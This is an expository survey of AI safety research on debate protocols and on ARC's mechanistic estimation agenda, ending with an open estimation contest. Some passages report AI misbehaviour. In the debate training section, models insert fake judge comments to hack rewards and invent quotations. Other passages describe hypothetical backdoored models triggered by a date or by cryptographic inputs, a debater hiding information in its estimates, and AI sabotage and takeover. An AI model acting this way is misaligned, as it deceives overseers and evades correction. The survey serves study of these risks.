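The theorems leave experiments to settle whether real arguments are stable, whether debaters know the answers to their own subclaims, whether training reaches the equilibrium, and whether human answers to the lowest-level questions are good enough. Most experiments with language models have addressed the simpler question of whether a judge decides more accurately after a debate.

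The earliest experiment, in the 2018 paper, used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time, which rose to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. Later experiments used text. In the reading experiments from *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge could not see the story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long, but the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from it. In a version called "consultancy", the judge hears from a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy.

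Khan and colleagues (2024) repeated this with language models as debaters. Model judges reached 76 per cent accuracy and human judges 88 per cent, against 48 and 60 per cent without any help. The experiment also came close to testing a premise of the theory, that the best play favours the truth. If it does, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues found this improvement when they selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

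The judges in these experiments lacked the decisive evidence, so debate may have helped mainly by finding the right quotation. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weaker models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate still tended to beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly. These results concern accuracy and do not affect the theorems. Beating consultancy is also a modest achievement when the consultant has to lie half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in the human version arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

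Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed that handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Their consultant defended its own answer, and their critic could agree or disagree with it. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and scored how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers. Under their main prompt, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure these two conditions before relying on a debate.

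They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing. This matters because, in theory, debate gets its power from many turns, and a debate with a small, fixed number of turns probably falls well short of PSPACE. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models get only a few steps into a back-and-forth argument before accuracy decays, so experiments on them are not yet in the regime he cares about. He may be right, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any disappointing result as premature.

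*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped human judges more than it helped most model judges. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, while with consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so debate mostly brought misinformed people back to slightly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this rise was far from statistically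 significant.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. One part of the study tested a theoretical proposal by Voudouris and colleagues, who had argued that a dishonest debater could exploit a judge's systematic errors and that a varied jury might prevent this. With weighted voting, panels of people improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no method of combining model judges helped significantly.

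Truth could also win debates because it is easier to argue for what one believes, and the finding in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) fits that. But a model's beliefs can be false, so the finding is more direct evidence that debate favors sincere arguments than that it favors true ones.

### Experiments that train the debaters

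The theorems apply when debaters play well, but prompting a model to debate does not make it play well. Early attempts to train debaters, including the work in Radhakrishnan (2023), *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later reported an improvement on reading comprehension questions. In both studies, the debaters argued for assigned answers, with no tree of subclaims.

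*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative training experiment so far. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice submitted a solution and the judge ruled on it. In the debate version, Bob first added a critique of at most 50 to 150 words. The same model played both Alice and Bob. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour of her solution, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers used the correct answers only to evaluate the results.

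In the baseline, the judge's rewards rose while Alice's accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions less than a third of the way through training. With debate, the judge remained able to tell right from wrong for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 in the baseline and 77.3 with training directly on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though not the higher peak, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

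This experiment tests a premise of debate as well as a judge, because the debaters learned by playing the game. Kenton and colleagues played early and late versions of Alice and Bob against each other and found that win rates roughly settled after 40 per cent of training, with no clear cycling. Less reassuringly, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length when there was no word limit, and Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Even with a limit, Bob learned to quibble over ambiguous wording and rarely conceded, despite a prompt to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations. Adding a rebuttal from Alice helped in that case, which is some evidence that longer debates are useful.

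In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the correct answers. Bob learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions, but only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. This casts some doubt on the theory's assumption that a debater who knows the truth can convince the judge of it, though they could not tell whether the judge was too hard to persuade or too erratic for Bob to learn from.

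Their game was also much simpler than the ones in the theorems, with no subclaims, probabilities or recursion. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate itself, training agents with a language model on long texts with checkable answers. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory's assumptions, they describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. Of the experiments described here, theirs tests the protocol most directly, but we can't tell from one failure whether the theory's assumptions or the training was at fault.

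### What a safety case would need

The safety-case sketch that Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI published in 2025 shows where such results would fit. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the system stays honest during deployment because training continues, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. The table divides these claims, together with the conditions of the theorems, into assumptions that experiments could address.

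| Assumption | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Debate gives the judge a more accurate signal | Partly tested. Elasky and colleagues found gains for three of five model pairs, and Carro and colleagues for people but not for most model judges |
| Training brings the debaters close to equilibrium | Partly tested. Kenton and colleagues saw win rates settle, but only with limits on the critic, and Guan and Hou report a failure |
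| The model does not avoid behaviours that training would change | Barely tested. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction |
| Real questions have stable arguments | Not measured |
| Debaters know the answers to their own subclaims | Not measured for recursive debates |
| Human answers are accurate enough at the bottom | Indirectly tested, through human judges of whole debates |
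| Honesty lasts through deployment | Not tested |
| The deployment tolerates occasional errors | Depends on the use, so debate experiments cannot settle it |

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the first of these, and only where a program can verify the answer. Kenton and colleagues call their misalignment test mild, because a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly is not trying to protect its aims from training.

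Theory and practice are furthest apart in the second row. Irving and his co-founders at Resolution, a nonprofit where several debate theorists now work, wrote that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good Bob exists and is fairly small, but not that training would find it. The proof constructs this Bob through a series of corrections, each of which requires the true answers, and obtaining those would take exponential computing power.

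Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a well-prepared opponent. Kenton and colleagues split each batch about equally between the two roles, so their result doesn't test that advice. Li and colleagues' protocol makes Bob easier to prepare, since his honest strategy is an explicit procedure, but Alice must still learn from debates in which a lie may go unpunished 63 times out of 64.

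An honest answer may not be enough to ensure safety either. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually choose among several acceptable estimates or arguments and still win. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice could shade each estimate slightly, within the judge's tolerance, and convey unrelated information through the pattern. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a theoretical result about one protocol, but it weakens the argument that honest verdicts make a system safe.

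### How much the experiments have changed the theory

Experiments have changed the core of the debate agenda once, but substantially. The OpenAI team's serial experiments uncovered obfuscated arguments, which showed that the 2018 protocol would not work for realistic debaters. Theorists designed doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate in response. But those experiments were part of the core rather than the periphery.

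The larger body of work on judges' accuracy has had little visible effect on the theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, mention the experiments of 2023 and 2024 in a sentence or two, as evidence that debate can help. The theory changed in 2026 because theorists found an error, recognised stability as a quantity already known in another branch of complexity theory, and proved a limit. The experiments have been more useful to people who want to train models with debate now. These people have learned to limit the length of the critic's output and to check that the critic is better than the judge.

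This feedback is weak, but the experiments are still connected to the theory, because a feasible one could change the theorists' plans. None of the experiments described here measured *ρ*, but somebody could measure it in the arguments that AI systems give on real research questions. If it were usually small, the existing protocols would be worth building at full depth. If it were usually close to the number of subclaims, debate would take about as much work as checking everything, and Li and colleagues' limit implies that no protocol of the same kind could avoid this. Such a result would reach the theorists quickly, because Brown-Cohen, who helped to design all three later protocols, also worked on the 2026 training experiment.

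## Heuristic arguments and the attempt to beat random sampling

A judge in a debate sees only what the AI systems write. If a model behaves well throughout training but would behave badly later, its answers may give the judge nothing to object to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to catch such a model by reasoning about its weights.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that does what its developers want unless it finds signs in an input that the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different. To trigger this behavior in testing, developers would have to forge documents from 2032 well enough to fool a capable model. If they could estimate tiny probabilities from the model's weights, they would need only a distribution of documents in which a few might be convincing, so they could fill in details they cannot guess,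 such as the president's name, at random.

### Reasoning without proof

ARC's theory starts from heuristic arguments, the revisable estimates that mathematicians make when they have no proof. The basic tool in these arguments is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

Counting twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, shows how a heuristic argument works. A number near *x* has a chance of about 1/ln *x* of being prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a chance of about 1/(ln *x*)², and adding up these chances gives about 2.6 million pairs below a billion. But the two numbers are not independent, since if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2. Correcting for divisibility by every prime multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, which gives 3.43 million, close to the true count of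 3,424,506.

The first estimate was wrong for a reason, and accounting for that reason corrected it. Under the no-coincidence principle of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), there is always such a reason. Whenever a computation behaves in a way that a heuristic argument makes very unlikely, some structure explains it. Winer, writing for ARC, gives the example of a random reversible circuit that returns every input unchanged, which nobody would attribute to luck. The principle is a belief drawn from experience in mathematics and physics, and ARC has not proved it.

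### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC wants to apply this kind of reasoning to a model *M* together with a catastrophe detector *C*, a program that marks each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). If the inputs *x* come from a distribution *D*, the chance of a catastrophe is

𝔼[*C*(*M*(*x*))]

Developers would search for input distributions that make the probability of catastrophe high and train the model to make it low. If catastrophes are rare, developers can't feasibly measure this probability by the obvious method of running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes.

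Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold at once, and an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes about three million in total. The Alignment Research Center expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated, and does not expect people to understand it. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce the estimate.

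A capable model might also fool the detector. ARC proposes to address this with anomaly detection, a separate and less developed part of the plan.

### The matching sampling principle

A single artificial neuron is enough to compare calculation with sampling. Most of ARC's examples use the function ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If *X* has a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(*X*) is

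∫₀^∞ *x* · e^(−*x*²/2)/√(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of its square is 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34. The mean of *N* random samples therefore has an expected squared error of about 0.34/*N*. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.006, while the calculation gives any number of digits.

Whole networks rarely allow an exact calculation, so ARC asks for an approximation that is at least as good as sampling for the same amount of computing. Its matching sampling principle concerns a network architecture *M* with parameters θ. The network's input has two parts: a context *c*, which stays fixed during each estimate, and *x*, over which the estimator has to average. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator *G* such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, with which *G* meets three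 conditions for every tolerance ε:

- *G* takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- On average over random contexts, *G* is at least as accurate as the mean of 1/ε² samples: 𝔼_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − 𝔼_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].
- *G* is mechanistic.

The context *c* prevents the explanation π from just containing the answer for *G* to copy. Since π cannot depend on *c*, it has to be useful for a range of questions about the network.

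An estimator that is "mechanistic", in the informal sense used here, may check inputs picked at random, but it may not assume that they are representative of the rest. Suppose that a simple heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, and that the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. If the inputs are strings of *n* bits, a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it would change the estimate only for the hundred inputs checked. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, which would allow the estimator to put the average at 1.

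ARC claims only that its estimators can match sampling, because some behaviour may be effectively random. If an average depends on 1,024 unpredictable computations and there is time to check only 512 of them, no explanation will improve the estimate much. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC expects an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling to do much better on them. The safety plan depends on this expectation, which does not follow from the principle.

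Somebody also has to find the explanation, so under a second version of the principle, every training procedure has an explaining procedure that runs alongside it, takes at most a constant multiple of the time, and builds up π as training builds up the network. If explaining a model cost as much as training it, developers' costs would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

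### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed estimator tracks the distribution of a network's activations from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. This becomes difficult at the second layer, where the incoming values are neither normally distributed nor independent.

Two neurons compute *a* = ReLU(*X*) and *b* = ReLU(−*X*) from the same standard normal input *X*, and a third computes ReLU(*a* − *b*). Since *a* − *b* = *X*, the third neuron's average is 0.399. If we treat *a* and *b* as independent, *a* − *b* has mean 0 and variance 0.68, and we estimate the average as √0.68 × 0.399 ≈ 0.33. Their covariance is actually −0.159, negative because *a* and *b* are never positive together. Including it raises the variance of *a* − *b* to 1 and the estimate to the exact value.

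If the third neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b*) instead, the covariance is not enough. The sum *a* + *b* is |*X*|, which is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true average is 0.798. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance extends below zero, and ReLU sets those negative values to zero, which raises the estimate to 0.824. A better estimate has to account for the distribution's skew.

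Cumulants are a series of statistics that supply such information in order. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. From the third order on, they are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent and standard normal, each has a variance of 1 and every other cumulant is zero.
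2. Pass the cumulants through a layer's weight matrix *W*. This step is exact: the means μ become *W*μ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, and higher cumulants follow the same pattern.
3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU. The algorithm replaces it with a polynomial that fits well for a normal distribution with the neuron's mean and variance, then works out the new cumulants up to some order *K* and drops the rest.
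4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and read the estimate off the means at the output.

Raising *K* makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, but it takes a lot of computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, nearly 17 million third-order ones and over four billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are duplicates.

### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this method at ARC on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They drew the weights at random, gave the estimator the weights of one network, and used it to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The networks are untrained, so they have no structure for an explanation to point out. π is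 therefore empty, and the weights themselves serve as the context.

The theorems Wu and colleagues prove hold for any fixed depth as the width *n* grows. Sampling reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order *n*²/ε². Their best algorithm takes time of order *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*². The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but they expect to be able to extend the results to ReLU, which the experiments mostly used.

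The experiments used networks up to 256 neurons wide, and Wu and colleagues obtained the true averages from 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

Depth hurts because each layer adds to the error of the approximation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with *L* hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

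*c*_K · (*L*/*n*)^*K*

where *c*_K is a constant for each *K*. Their measurements roughly fit this. Going from four layers to eight therefore multiplies the error by about 8 when *K* is 3 and by about 16 when *K* is 4, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth at all. A wider network would restore the advantage. But nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or for a narrow network at ever higher precision. The matching sampling principle covers both cases, so it remains unproved even for random MLPs.

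These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

The result on rare events is more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 only when a certain value exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need, their algorithm estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such event. The team also used the algorithm's estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees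 apply only to random weights and training makes the weights less random.

The theory contributed directly to the algorithm. In a wide random network, two different neurons are only weakly correlated, so dropping the higher-order terms that link them adds little error. But terms in which the same neuron appears more than once do not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues found this in their error analysis and added corrections for these terms. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped falling with width, as the analysis had predicted.

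### The missing inductive step

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a statement for the first case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Every network starts training with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a method that updates the explanation after each training step, so that the estimates stay accurate as the network learns. ARC calls its result part of the base case because it covers only one architecture, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

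Cumulant propagation does not solve this problem by itself. It drops high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but training can make particular ones important. ARC suspects that an explanation could show which ones to track, perhaps by describing a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. This amounts to compressing the weights. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. For example, the network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure would then be in the scrambled weights.

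Winer uses cryptography to argue for following a network through training instead of analysing it at the end. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this well, no analysis of the finished network would be reliable in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

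In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported "substantial progress", though not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the output weights trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, many of which ARC cannot explain, though it can explain a few. ARC has spent the most time on a family of models that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

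The smallest model ARC discusses in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its answer depends on the sign of an expression that is linear within each of a few input regions. In all but two regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (1 in 2π × 2,048). This estimate agrees closely with the measured rate and took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

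ARC could not analyse larger models region by region, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For a model with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC exploited approximate symmetries and roughly matched sampling. The next model ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of them holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a competitive estimate of that model's accuracy.

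The random networks with four hidden layers have 327,680 weights. ARC can estimate their average output far better than sampling can, but it would see even matching sampling on the 432-parameter model as a major breakthrough. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty here, and success on ever larger random networks would be weak evidence that the methods work on trained ones.

### How a new goal made the theory easier to share

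*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, even among AI safety organisations. Before 2025, ARC was looking for good mechanistic estimates but had no standard for when one was good enough. It also wanted to develop a formal language for heuristic arguments in general, which mathematics has never had.

ARC had also run experiments, which Hilton described, on small language models with one to four layers. A harmless event, such as the model ranking the word "tree" first, stood in for a catastrophe. The methods had to estimate probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and each could use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. ARC's best method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects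 for that bias. ARC's method used only the final hidden layer, so this was a weak test of the larger idea. ARC then turned to theory on simpler models.

The Alignment Research Center credits its faster progress in 2025 to a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling. The goal gave every problem the same test, which anyone can apply with a proof or a computer. It also split the theory into problems that different people can work on, such as random transformers, narrow networks, or random networks that reuse the same weights at every step. By 2026 the center had turned the problem of random MLPs into a public contest.

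ARC's work on random products shows how a method found for one such problem can carry over to others. Hilton and colleagues multiply in each factor exactly, then simplify the result before moving to the next, keeping the parts most likely to matter for later factors. The same method gave estimates that roughly matched or beat sampling for the overlap of random half-spaces and for random logic puzzles, though it remained further behind sampling for permanents.

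The new goal changed the theory as well as how ARC divided the work. Cumulant propagation had existed since 2022, but ARC found the corrections that make it accurate only after setting out to beat sampling. So far, though, nearly all the problems ARC can hand out are about random objects and belong to the base case. One possible exception is the problem of random networks that reuse their weights. Such networks can in principle run any program, and interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance, so a solution might bring ARC much closer to the general principle.

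### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in the plan. In his 2025 posts on the plan's obstacles, he compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The mathematical and empirical team studied tiny networks, which he likened to laying bricks in Liverpool. The conceptual researchers discussed how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write, which he likened to building the road in New York. Most of his objections concern the gap between these two lines of work.

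Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle itself. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the Hadamard conjecture, a short statement about square grids of +1s and −1s, to be true, but ARC's researchers had looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and had not found one. Matolcsi thought it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on such an argument existing.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the world contains a man of that name, and nothing inside the model explains why. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may take anything as given, it could also treat as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, and this could conceal deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

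One ARC researcher replied at the time that the strongest case for the agenda was an intermediate goal, a formal framework that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. After some discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of facts learned from data. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a fuller answer. According to this researcher, ARC might have accepted as a brute fact, when Matolcsi was there, that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now holds that everything inside a purely computational system needs explaining, so a good estimator should be able to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning.

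Under the new view, only facts about the outside world may go unexplained, and simpler ones are better. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not choose it as a starting point. This answer is clearer than the old one and easier to refute, but ARC has not tested it on a network trained on real data. The researcher also acknowledged that ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to include.

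Matolcsi's worry about capacity allocation was that a search for explanations would run out of resources before it reached anything relevant to safety. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and the search could waste its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. In 2026, ARC responded by separating the explanation from the computing time. The explanation covers what training built into the model, and the estimator handles the endless unimportant detail by calculating for longer. This removes the need to ration explanations in advance, but it commits ARC to explaining all of a model's learned structure, which Matolcsi agreed makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

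Some of his objections would apply even if ARC could find explanations. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor at present. Those factors have an astronomically small chance of appearing in any distribution that developers can sample from, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledges the problem, and Hilton suggested that developers could describe a distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs that pass a certain cryptographic test, without being able to produce such an input. It is not yet known whether an estimator could handle such a description.

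Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious version of the plan would work at roughly zero, while his colleagues at ARC usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He thought the work might still produce a useful technique along the way, and that people should then judge ARC's work by the same standards as other research on model internals.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He was betting that good explanations exist and that people can find them for neural networks with reasonable effort. He was much less sure of the second bet, which is a claim about how the required effort grows. He saw some grounds for optimism in the history of mathematics, where people have discovered surprising phenomena and reliably explained them, both by hand. Training now finds far more complicated phenomena automatically, and ARC is betting that a similar automatic search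 can find the explanations without much more effort. AlgZoo bears directly on this bet, because ARC's researchers have put far more effort into explaining the 432-parameter model than anyone needed to train it. But they did much of that work by hand, and the bet is about an automatic search that nobody has built yet.

Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals were to find explanations automatically for trained models, extend them to models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He regarded the agenda as a backup because he saw only a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Overall, he guessed that a few years of ARC's work might lower the risk of an AI takeover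 from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

These figures are the judgement of one person, who runs the organisation. He forecast that a failure might well show within six to twelve months, so a verdict could come soon. In the discussion of his announcement, ARC told a reader that it could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. It also said it was prepared to give up on any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training.

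## What an open contest returned to the theory of heuristic arguments

In late May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, an open contest to write a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. Hundreds of people took part, most with a great deal of help from language models, and many published detailed records of what they tried.

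### Task, budget and prizes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest for several reasons. It was very confident that somebody could improve on its methods, which broke down in deep networks. Progress on some of its core problems could now be measured by scores that people could lower step by step. Language models were also quickly getting better at this kind of work, and ARC wanted to be ready to use them. Entrants could use any method, although ARC expected the best ones to avoid sampling.

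ARC chose random networks because they are the base case of its plan, and because entries would be harder to judge fairly on trained networks. With trained networks, entrants could do a lot of computation in advance to fit a predictor to many examples, and a mechanistic method would struggle to compete with that predictor.

AIcrowd compared each estimate with a reference that it had made by running the network on a very large number of random inputs. The score for a network was

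squared error × max(0.1, *C*/*B*)

where *C* is the computation used and *B* the budget, and lower scores were better. AIcrowd counted arithmetic operations instead of time, so faster hardware gave no advantage. A plain sampler could not improve its score by using more of the budget, because ten times as many samples cut the error to a tenth but cost ten times as much. Entrants had to get more accuracy out of each operation.

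| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × depth of the networks | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes for the best scores | none | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best idea | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. Phase 1 had 311 entrants, according to *predicting a network without running* by the security engineer jamesrahenry. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports that Phase 2 had 139 entrants on its leaderboard on 10 September, five weeks before the phase closed.

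AIcrowd based the prizes on a later test with new networks, and it was due to name the Phase 2 winners on 15 November 2026. The scores below come from the public leaderboards before that test, so they are provisional. The participants provided the explanations of how the methods work and most of the measurements supporting them.

### Why sampling won Phase 1

In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to combine variants of ARC's third-order cumulant propagation with learned networks that took the cumulants as inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced that the next round's networks were four times as deep. ARC expected the extra depth to favour entrants who took the mechanistic analysis further. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) later reported that the best methods instead tended to be variations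 on sampling.

ARC's theory had suggested this. Under Wu and colleagues' conjecture, the relative squared error of third-order propagation grows with the cube of the ratio of depth to width. That cube is 1/32,768 in the warm-up and 1/512 in Phase 1, while the relative squared error of 65,000 random samples is about 1/65,000 in both. The propagation error also depends on an unknown constant, so these figures don't show exactly where sampling overtakes propagation. But going from 8 layers to 32 should have made the squared error of propagation 64 times larger.

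The successful samplers picked their inputs as a set rather than independently. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so only the input's direction has to be sampled. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of directions called a Kerdock design. The full design has 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, and taking each axis in both directions gives 66,048 directions. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees, so the directions cover the sphere very evenly. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

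Other entrants soon proved that there was little left to gain from choosing directions in this way. As *A technique census of Phase 1* reports, one showed that for very wide networks no fixed set of the same size, with positive weights, can beat the full design by more than about 0.02 per cent. (jamesrahenry, who also competed, compiled this census with the help of a language model.)

The next table compares Phase 1 scores with the score of plain sampling, which was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The last two rows are hypothetical.

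| Method | Times better than plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Best score left on the board (method unpublished) | 35 |
| Team Puffi's entry for score | 7 |
| skye_nygaard's geometric design | 4.2 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 0.4 |
| Formula with exact means and covariances | 12 |
| Formula with exact skewness and kurtosis as well | 79 |

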